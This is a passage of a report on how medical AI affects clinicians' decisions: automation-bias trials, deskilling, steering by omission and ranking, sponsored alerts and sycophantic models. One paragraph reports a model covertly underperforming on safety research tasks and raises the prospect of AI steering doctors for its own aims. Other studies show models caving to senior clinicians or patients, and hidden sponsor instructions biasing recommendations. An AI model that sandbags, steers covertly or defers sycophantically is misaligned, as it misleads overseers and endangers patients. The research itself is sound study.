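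A smaller experiment compared the same ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service with and without AI, tracking their eyes as they read 60 examinations. Of the cancers the AI failed to flag, the median reader caught 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Readers also paid less visual attention to those cases with the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The test included far more AI errors than a real clinic would see, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

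In the largest of the early experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Most of that loss came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

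Regulators had suggested that explanations would help clinicians catch such errors, so about half of the participants also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the biased model's explanations obviously wrong, highlighting only areas unrelated to the illness. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. That differed by about two points from the result without explanations, which could easily be due to chance. The study was a web survey of fairly young clinicians, most of whom did not specialize in reading X-rays. Radiologists might have made better use of the images.

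### Physicians trained to question AI

Doctors who understand AI's weaknesses might be better at noticing its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues published a trial of 44 AI-trained physicians, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, in NEJM AI in April 2026. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

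The physicians, who worked in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional medical resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

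Physicians given unaltered AI recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The second group ranked the right diagnosis first in about 76% of cases, compared with about 90% for the first group. These figures cover all six cases, but only three had inserted errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the drop there would have been about twice as large, or roughly 28 points.

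The physicians could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. Making the AI optional therefore did not protect them from its errors, at least when they had about 12 minutes per case.

The trial is weaker evidence for the value of training than some summaries suggest. Because every participant had taken the course, Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The comparison group also received good advice rather than none, so some of the 14-point difference may come from the benefit of that advice. Separating this benefit from the harm done by bad advice would have required a third group working without AI.

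Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source would have misled the physicians. Sánchez describes an experiment that gives this some support. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. "Automation bias" may therefore be a misleading name for what the trial measured.

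If doctors are too ready to accept confident advice from anyone, warnings about machines may do little, and hospitals may need a different remedy. But clinician review would be no better a safeguard. Hospitals ask doctors to catch the AI's errors, and a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off just because a senior colleague's advice could have led to the same mistake.

### An AI that gradually fails

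An AI system can also work well for months and then start to fail, perhaps because of a technical fault or a change in the data it receives. Schlicker and colleagues simulated this with a system that classified recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 experienced physicians.

Each participant classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate, but edited its recommendations so that they were right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the on-screen picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

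Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. They did not follow it blindly, since doing so would have given them a score of zero, but a participant who realized it was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer each time. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, only 18 of the 48 participants said it had become less reliable.

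The experiment also tested cognitive forcing, a design that makes clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Half of the participants classified each recording and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. The first group did worse in the last block, with 52% correct compared with 65%, although the researchers had expected it to reject more of the AI's mistakes.

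The accuracy of these participants' unaided first answers stayed about the same throughout, so they had not become worse at the task. They lost marks by replacing correct answers with incorrect ones after seeing the AI's recommendation. As the AI got worse, their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question themselves instead of the system.

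This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a doctor thinks she is right about 80% of recordings and the AI is right about 96%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about 22 recordings in every 100, and the AI would be right on 19 of those, so it would make sense for her to change her answer when they disagree. If the AI's accuracy then fell to 50%, they would disagree on 50 recordings, and she would be right on 40 of them. But unless somebody told her the correct answers, she would see only that they disagreed more often. She might conclude that the recordings had got harder, or that she was tired.

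Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's helps a doctor who would otherwise never have formed one, but it doesn't help her decide which is right when the two disagree. On a ward, she could often find out by examining the patient again or ordering an ultrasound of the heart, whereas these participants could only replay the same recording. Cognitive forcing might work better on a ward, especially if disagreement automatically led to another test.

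The experiment is also small, and real systems rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. The mismatched pictures may have contributed to the poor scores in the last block. Still, the participants worked in a quiet room at their own pace, and most doctors don't have those conditions.

Cognitive forcing may be worth using for other reasons. People acting as jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the images without AI. Schlicker and colleagues think an unaided first reading could also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time.

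### Errors in written text

A doctor checking an AI's answer about a heart sound has only one answer to judge, whereas an LLM may write several paragraphs about a patient, any sentence of which could be false. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026, in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. Some of the information contained hallucinations, which are statements the model had invented. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none.

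They also did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which gives hospitals little reason to expect that doctors who skim routine text will slow down for anything dangerous. More experienced doctors would probably catch more of the inventions, as they did with the mammograms, but they would need to catch several times as many for their review to be a strong safeguard.

Experienced doctors also miss errors in drafted messages. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 practising primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious errors that four of the drafts contained:

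- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited it but left the error in. Only five of the 20 caught the error in the reply about the child. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

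These results could understate how often physicians catch errors, because physicians may take less care with invented patients than with their own. They could also overstate it, because more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious error, and rarer errors are harder to catch.

Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who had no chatbot, to see whether the first group simply adopted the assessment. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors were evidently not copying the assessments wholesale, but the similarity of the notes does not show what they would have done with a seriously wrong assessment.

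### Whether training or explanations help

Training is the remedy hospitals can introduce most easily. Physicians in the Pakistan trial still made errors after a 20-hour course, but the trial does not show whether the course reduced them. A general warning that LLMs sometimes invent facts probably has limited value, because it does not help a doctor identify which statements are invented. Skitka's students had a general warning and still followed their faulty aid.

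Practice with feedback might help more. A course could give doctors realistic drafts containing deliberate errors, show them afterwards what they had missed, and repeat the exercise with the software they use at work. To test this, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained doctors and include cases where the AI is right, because a course that taught doctors to reject everything would also do harm.

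Explanations have a weaker record. Jabbour's participants did not benefit from explanations that should have revealed the error, and an LLM's explanation is often harder to see through because it can make a wrong answer sound reasonable. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations made diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having none. The students were novices, so qualified doctors might gain more from good explanations and see through more of the bad ones.

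An explanation may not describe how the AI reached its answer. Sánchez notes that the common methods produce an approximate explanation after the system has made its prediction. Two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. An LLM writes its explanation the same way it writes everything else, and Ashoo warns doctors against treating it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

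Ashoo divides checking an LLM's medical advice into three steps. The doctor must first confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them. She must then judge whether the model interpreted them properly, including their limitations and which patients they covered. Finally, she must decide whether the conclusion follows from the evidence as a whole and suits her patient. The first step is quick if the software links to the right passage, but the other two take much longer.

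Under the American exemption for decision support, a developer can supply everything the FDA asks for and still leave the doctor with a check that takes longer than her appointment. Sánchez prefers aids that take less effort, such as linked sources, a clear display of uncertainty and rules for when to pass a case to someone else.

### Accuracy cues

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one such aid in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors.

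One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two accuracy cues. The first was ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The second was a rating of the recommendation's accuracy in each case, shown as a number with a coloured traffic light. The researchers based this rating on the average from three LLMs of different families.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the real benefit could be small or quite large. The 7.6-point gain is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

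The case-specific cue probably accounted for most of the effect, although this can't be confirmed because the trial tested both cues together. It gave physicians a reason to look harder at particular recommendations, which a general accuracy figure cannot do. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that a high accuracy figure made their participants too willing to give up correct answers.

The traffic light leaves part of the checking to other AI systems, which works only if they make different mistakes from the first. In the chest-pain case, an amber light next to the 76% might have prompted the junior doctor to consider other conditions. But if the three checking models had read the same summary of the patient's notes, with the old scan left out, they could all have given a green light to a diagnosis that the scan would have cast doubt on.

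A green light on a wrong answer might well make a doctor less careful than no light. Future trials should count wrong answers with a green light separately, because a rise in the average score could hide them. The cues are still the most promising of these remedies so far, because they direct a doctor's limited attention to the cases that seem to need it.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

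Many clinicians share the ACP's worry about deskilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected adenomas on the screen as the doctor works, and it is useful partly because the doctor can check each mark by looking at that spot. In one trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and in 40.4% when they did not.

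Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when doctors who had started using such software worked without it. Four centres in Poland introduced the software in late 2021, and afterwards whether a colonoscopy used AI depended on its date, according to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025). The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the change. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

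Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The confidence interval for this six-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the fall was real and due to the software, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

That is far from certain, because the researchers did not compare these centres with others that had no AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed over the winter. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they had grown used to prompts. That would harm patients just as much but would probably be easier to reverse.

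By contrast, at one endoscopy centre that installed the software in half of its rooms, doctors' detection rate without it did not decline over three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seem to have improved faster. This study was also observational, and a single centre may have unusually good doctors or teaching. In both studies, doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without AI, so neither shows what would happen in a hospital that used it for every patient.

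Health leaders disagree about how much any loss of skill would matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System recalls worrying that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they no longer need to, because better technology lets them treat many of those complications without open surgery.

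The comparison works for skills that the technology has made unnecessary, but it is less reassuring about the skill of checking the technology. A surgeon who cannot open an abdomen knows it and can call a colleague who can, whereas a doctor who has become worse at spotting adenomas has no such warning, because she does not see the ones she misses.

The question is even harder for trainees, who may never acquire the skill. In the same article, Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, asks how hospitals should train the next generation and which skills clinicians need to retain. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and they had probably learned to read mammograms largely without AI.

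A hospital could preserve some of that experience by having doctors work without AI on certain days, in line with the WMA's call for regular practice. But if the software finds adenomas that doctors would otherwise miss, patients seen on those days will get worse care. Practicing on simulated cases and old recordings avoids that problem, and hospitals could try it first, if someone tests whether the practice carries over to real patients.

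## How AI can steer a decision that a clinician still makes

Seeded errors show whether doctors notice false statements, but an AI can also lead a doctor to the wrong decision with only true ones. One summary of the man with chest pain might describe a 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure. Another might add that a scan six years ago showed a slightly widened aorta. Both are accurate, but a doctor who reads the first will probably think of a heart attack, while one who reads the second has a reason to check the man's aorta before giving him anti-clotting drugs.

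Steering is harder to catch than plain error because checking the first summary sentence by sentence would not reveal the problem. *Implicit Framing in Obstetric Counseling Notes* (2026) points out that clinicians often influence patients through emphasis, omission and wording while meaning to be neutral. AI systems can influence clinicians in the same way.

### What a summary omits and what a list puts first

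Every summary omits something, so it should be judged by whether the missing facts are important. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that searches for important omissions. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions it found in each of 25 LLM-written summaries of hospital stays. In 24 of the 25, both clinicians confirmed at least one as clinically meaningful. They often disagreed, though. Of the 250 possible omissions, 141 seemed important to at least one clinician, but only 71 to both.

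The researchers also had an LLM look for omissions in the same accounts. For only 12 of the 25 accounts, its ten best candidates included an omission that both clinicians confirmed. A hospital therefore can't rely on a second LLM to find what the first left out.

Clinicians leave things out of summaries too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records and thought the AI's were better at avoiding important omissions. But only 40.5% agreed that the AI's summaries were free of superfluous information, compared with 91.9% for those written by clinicians. A busy doctor can also overlook a scan that is mentioned in a long summary. The AI's omissions may also follow a pattern, such as a tendency to skip old scans, which would affect every patient who has had one rather than the single patient affected when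 a colleague forgets to mention a scan.

The order in which an AI lists possible diagnoses can steer a clinician's decision. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

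Listing alternative diagnoses did not seem to make radiologists more critical of GPT-4's first choice. When that choice was wrong, 63% to 80% of the answers from radiologists who saw a list matched it, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. Among radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis, 25% to 31% of answers matched the wrong diagnosis.

These percentages come from very few cases. When GPT-4 listed several diagnoses, the first was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. When it gave only one, it was wrong in five, so the two groups did not see the same mistakes. Some radiologists might also have chosen the same wrong diagnosis without GPT-4. Still, the result raises doubts about the FDA's guidance, which treats software that gives a single answer as more directive than software that offers several options.

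### Drafted orders and persuasive explanations

A drafted order makes one choice easier than the others. The doctor in the chest-pain case can approve the drugs with a signature, but to order a scan first she has to cancel the draft and write her own. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026) describes a similar effect in chatbots for the public. Two chatbots might give identical advice to see a clinician, while one of them also puts a booking with an affiliated clinic one click away, and comparing only the advice would miss that difference.

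The draft can also depend on non-medical details, such as which options a menu lists. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) reports an experiment in which LLMs chose opioid doses for written cases. When the researchers added a middle option and "None of the above" to the menu without changing the cases, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 21 percentage points, or 14 points when the models could draw on guidelines. Someone designing an order menu could therefore unintentionally change the dose in the draft that a doctor sees. The experiment tested only the models, so it does not show how many doctors would have signed the drafts.

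Wording can make advice sound firmer than the evidence supports. Guideline panels use cautious language when the evidence is weak. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* raises the concern that LLMs may turn these cautious recommendations into definite advice. A doctor who reads only the AI's version cannot tell which recommendations the panel was unsure about.

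An explanation can also make it seem that the AI has taken more into account than it has. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested LLMs from four model families, which started from different default values. All of them changed their recommendations when patients stated what they wanted, but they often mentioned a preference in their written reasoning without changing their numerical recommendation in proportion. A doctor who read that the AI had considered her patient's wish to avoid surgery might reasonably assume that the recommendation reflected it.

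Explanations helped in the radiology experiment. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis, and they were no more likely than the single-diagnosis group to accept a wrong answer. This is more encouraging than Jabbour's result with highlighted X-rays, perhaps because radiologists can check written reasoning against what they know. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, which may explain part of the gain.

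There is little direct evidence that an LLM can talk a clinician out of a sound decision. In most of the relevant experiments, including the trials of automation bias, clinicians see a fixed answer that is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), for example, 46 physicians made 736 decisions on dermatology questions without knowing that some of the model's answers or citations were incorrect. These experiments do not test a model that selects true facts to favour one conclusion, or one that keeps arguing after the clinician disagrees.

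Doctors' own accounts can't fill this gap, because a doctor steered by an AI's omission or ranking would probably still report deciding independently. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German interview study, a trainee said of using LLMs, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That may be true, and several of the trainees said they worked out their own diagnosis before consulting the model.

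### An instruction or a flag

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that wording matters. In its experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to either send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

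Clinicians who decided without AI showed no significant bias. Others received advice from a language model that the researchers had deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. For some of them, the advice was worded as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The rest saw a flag from the model marking the call for risk of violence, in exactly the cases where the instruction version recommended the police.

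When clinicians received the instruction, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and about 1.5 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary did not mention. When they received the flag, neither difference was significant. Clinical experience gave little protection, since the instruction affected clinicians and non-experts alike.

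Each group had only 79 to 102 clinicians, and the race result for flags is uncertain enough that the effect could be as large as the one for instructions. The evidence is stronger on how far clinicians followed the biased model overall. An instruction to call the police nearly tripled the odds that they did so, while a flag had no detectable effect.

Flags also weaken the effect of good advice, though. When the model was unbiased, an instruction again nearly tripled the odds of a police call, but a flag raised them by only about half. A hospital that replaced every instruction with a flag would probably lose some of the benefit of an accurate system. For an alarm about a torn aorta, that loss could outweigh the protection against bad advice.

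The philosophy paper *Owning Decisions* argues that AI systems can favour certain goals and values even when they only describe a situation. For instance, somebody decided that the hotline software should flag a risk of violence, when it could have flagged how frightened the caller was.

### Labels that shape what doctors learn

An AI's classification of patients can influence a doctor's decisions long after she first sees it, because it affects what she later observes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered.

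The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for everyone in the first experiment and did nothing for anyone in the second. Afterwards, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each kind of patient, from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
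| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians rated the drug about 20 points higher for the patients with the favourable label, even though they had watched both groups recover at the same rate. This may be partly because they acted on the label. In the first experiment, they treated so many of the "high sensitivity" patients that on average they saw only about three of the 30 go without the drug, too few to learn how those patients did untreated. Neither their general attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how they used the drug in that experiment.

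The AI's labels alone don't explain the physicians' ratings, because in the second experiment they gave a useless drug an average rating of 47 even for patients whom the AI had labelled unpromising. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, and the high recovery rate made that mistake easy to make.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them the AI was untested, and doctors learn to respect established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiments also had no group without labels, and an earlier study found the same pattern in members of the public with labels that were not attributed to AI. On a real ward, doctors would have the patient's history and examination, and colleagues to ask.

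Doctors on a ward get feedback slowly, and some of it never arrives. If a risk score marks certain patients with chest pain as low risk, doctors will order fewer scans for them and find fewer torn aortas. The hospital's records will then seem to confirm that these patients were low risk. This can happen even if each doctor makes a sensible decision on the evidence she has.

### An alert that an opioid company paid for

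This steering doesn't require bad intentions, but a company can also pay for it. Practice Fusion sold electronic health records software that showed doctors alerts as they worked. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, and admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes that the settlement identified the payer only as "Pharma Co. X".

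According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion asked an opioid company for nearly $1 million at the height of the opioid crisis to create an alert about pain that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The company's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. Practice Fusion promoted the deal as a good return on investment because doctors would prescribe more of the drugs.

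The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made 13 similar deals with drug companies. It said that the sponsors helped choose the guidelines behind an alert and the criteria for showing it, that they sometimes drafted the wording, and that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion admitted only to the opioid deal, so the claims about the other 13 remain allegations.

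Practice Fusion paid about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture. The remaining $118.6 million or so settled civil claims, some of which concerned false statements about what the software could do rather than the alerts. The agreement also required the company to publish documents about its conduct and have an independent organisation approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. This was the first criminal case against a health records company.

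The doctors kept their formal authority, since they could dismiss the alert and they signed every prescription. But they needed to know who had paid for the alert. Checking it against its source might not have helped them, because a sponsor who picks the guideline can choose a genuine one that suits its product.

The case proves that a company sold influence over prescribing, but not how much the alerts changed what clinicians prescribed. The Department of Justice says that clinicians wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but some of those patients would have received the drugs anyway. The alerts were also much simpler than current AI. An LLM could adapt its wording to each patient and doctor, so investigators would have no standard wording to examine.

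### Advertising in clinicians' AI tools

Drug and device companies place advertisements beside relevant content in OpenEvidence, an AI search engine for medical research that is free to health professionals. About 65% of US doctors used it in April 2026, according to an NBC News report cited in Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*. EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians’ medical search* puts its advertising revenue at about $150 million a year.

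OpenEvidence (2024) says advertisers cannot influence its answers, separate systems produce the answers and display the advertisements, and it labels advertisements clearly. It also says advertising lets doctors in small practices use the same service as those in large institutions, which is a real benefit. But its policy allows "native advertisements", which usually means advertisements designed to look like the content around them, and the company can change the policy at any time.

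An advertisement beside an AI tool's answer could affect what a doctor prescribes, even if no advertiser influences the answer itself. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* notes that recommendations for medical journals advise against selling advertisements to appear next to articles about the same product. EBSCO sells a competing subscription service, but its comparison with journals is fair. According to Populer's summary of their Viewpoint, Nina Singh and Michelle Mello want advertisements to be clearly labeled and separated from the answers, with strict limits on targeting them at particular clinical questions.

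Marketers are also interested in the answers themselves. Precision AQ's *What Physicians See When They Search Your Drug* warns drug companies that an AI's answer may rest on a competitor's three-year-old study because the platform has not indexed their own newer one. Getting the newer study indexed would sometimes give doctors better information. It is also a way for a company to try to change what doctors read without paying the platform.

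Wójcik and colleagues searched for evidence that sponsors already influence the medical answers of health chatbots and found little. One study found LLM answers less commercially biased than ordinary internet search. Wójcik and Rulkiewicz each work for a private health care provider, and they caution that being able to configure a chatbot for profit does not mean anyone has done so.

Outside medicine, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 LLMs and found that most recommended a more expensive flight when hidden instructions mentioned a sponsor. A short request from the user for a table removed the effect in every model. Doctors could make the same request when comparing drugs, but the method has not had a comparable test in medicine, and they would have to remember to use it every time.

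### When the AI agrees with the doctor

A doctor can also influence the AI. If she tells an LLM what she suspects and asks for its opinion, it may repeat her own idea in what looks like a second opinion.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how a clinician's input affects a model's diagnoses, using 61 difficult published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first analysed a case by itself. It was then given the case again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and told to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which at least three of the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 66% to 94%.

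Every model did better when the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, and the average model included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this improvement was copying. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the average model did 5.4 points worse than it had alone, and GPT-4o did almost 30 points worse. The models also repeated harmful next steps. Expert clinicians had rated some of these steps as capable of causing death, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of them at least once in 20 runs, compared with 11% for one version of Gemini 3 Pro.

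The researchers then had the clinician argue for a particular diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it had started with the wrong answer and the clinician argued for the right one, but it also switched 97% of the time when it had started with the right answer and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a right answer only 6% to 7% of the time, so their agreement was better evidence. But when they had started with a wrong answer, they accepted a correct argument only about a quarter of the time.

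A model's answer can also depend on who the clinician is. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 exam-style questions, each with a clinician's answer. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its own answer 3.5% of the time when the clinician was a medical student and 14.4% of the time when the clinician was a specialist. The models were also more likely to switch when told that the physician had got all nine previous cases right, although they never saw those cases. Invented reasoning for a wrong answer changed about 30% of the answers that had been right.

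An AI that defers more to senior doctors is a poor way to catch mistakes in a hospital. Colleagues already find a senior doctor's errors the hardest to challenge, and the AI would be more likely to go along with those errors. A junior doctor with the right idea might get less support than she deserves. GPT-4o did slightly worse when a medical student gave it the correct answer than when it received no advice.

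Patients and old records can influence the AI in the same way. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 19 models played an emergency doctor while a simulated patient pressed for a scan, antibiotics or opioids that guidelines advised against. Two models never gave in, and at least one always did. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how an AI can repeat a false recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care. If an AI interviews the patient and reads the notes before drafting a plan, the doctor may mistake the patient's demand or an earlier colleague's error for the AI's own assessment.

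Lopez and colleagues suggest that doctors ask the AI for its analysis before sharing any of their own. That fits well with cognitive forcing, as long as the doctor records her first judgement where the model cannot read it. Telling the model "I am not confident in my reasoning" also restored much of the accuracy lost to misleading input, while keeping the benefit of good input. Both studies used written cases, and newer models may be less influenced by what a doctor tells them. But models differed so much that a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

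### Accidents, companies and models

Most of the steering in these experiments would be accidental in a clinic. Nobody wants the summary to omit the scan, and the person who adds an option to a menu does not expect it to change the dose. A hospital has a fair chance of finding such problems by testing, because nobody is hiding them.

A company that steers decisions for money has a reason to hide it, so payment records and contracts matter more for detecting it. Deliberate and accidental steering can also overlap, since a developer may be slow to correct an accidental default that sells more of its own tests.

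A third possibility is that a model might steer doctors in pursuit of its own aims, which would leave no payment to trace. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. That is not clinical evidence, and none of the medical experiments here shows a model steering doctors for its own ends.

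### What makes influence illegitimate

An AI's advice is supposed to influence doctors, and the AI would be useless if they ignored every recommendation. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning made better diagnoses partly because it changed their minds. An AI that put a patient's old scan at the top of the summary, in red, would also be steering the doctor, and might save the patient's life by doing so.

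One way to tell good influence from bad is to ask whether the doctor would still accept it if she knew how it worked. This is a better test than the outcome alone, since honest advice is sometimes wrong and a sponsored alert will sometimes suit the patient. She would not mind learning that the software had put the scan first because a widened aorta makes a tear more likely. But doctors who learned that an opioid company's marketing department had helped design the pain alert would have had good reason to distrust it.

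Defaults that serve more than one purpose can also pass this test. A hospital might set its order form to default to the cheaper of two equally effective antibiotics, and most doctors would accept that if the hospital told them. They might object if the hospital owned a share in the manufacturer, even though the drug and the default were the same. Labeling a recommendation as paid for helps, but the doctor must still work out how much less to trust it.

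The test is harder to apply when doctors disagree about what matters. One might welcome an AI that leans towards aggressive treatment and another might not, and the patient may agree with neither. When a choice depends on what the patient is willing to risk, both the doctor and the patient need to know which way the AI leans. Telling only the doctor would expose the patient to influence he had no chance to accept.

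Accidental omissions fail the test too, even when nobody is to blame. The doctor in the chest-pain case would have objected if she had known that the summary left out a scan of the aorta, but the summary gave no sign that the scan existed.

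## Decisions that never reach a clinician

A rule that clinicians must review AI outputs protects only patients whose cases come up for review. The man with chest pain would still have spent two hours in the queue, no matter how carefully the doctors had followed such a rule.

Cases can go without clinician review in four ways. A government can authorise software to decide alone. Software can sort patients or scans before anyone looks at them. A clinician can sign a decision without considering the case. An AI agent can act in a health record before anyone approves the action. Not all of these are failures, since a regulator may have good reasons to authorise a bypass.

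### Eye screening without an eye doctor

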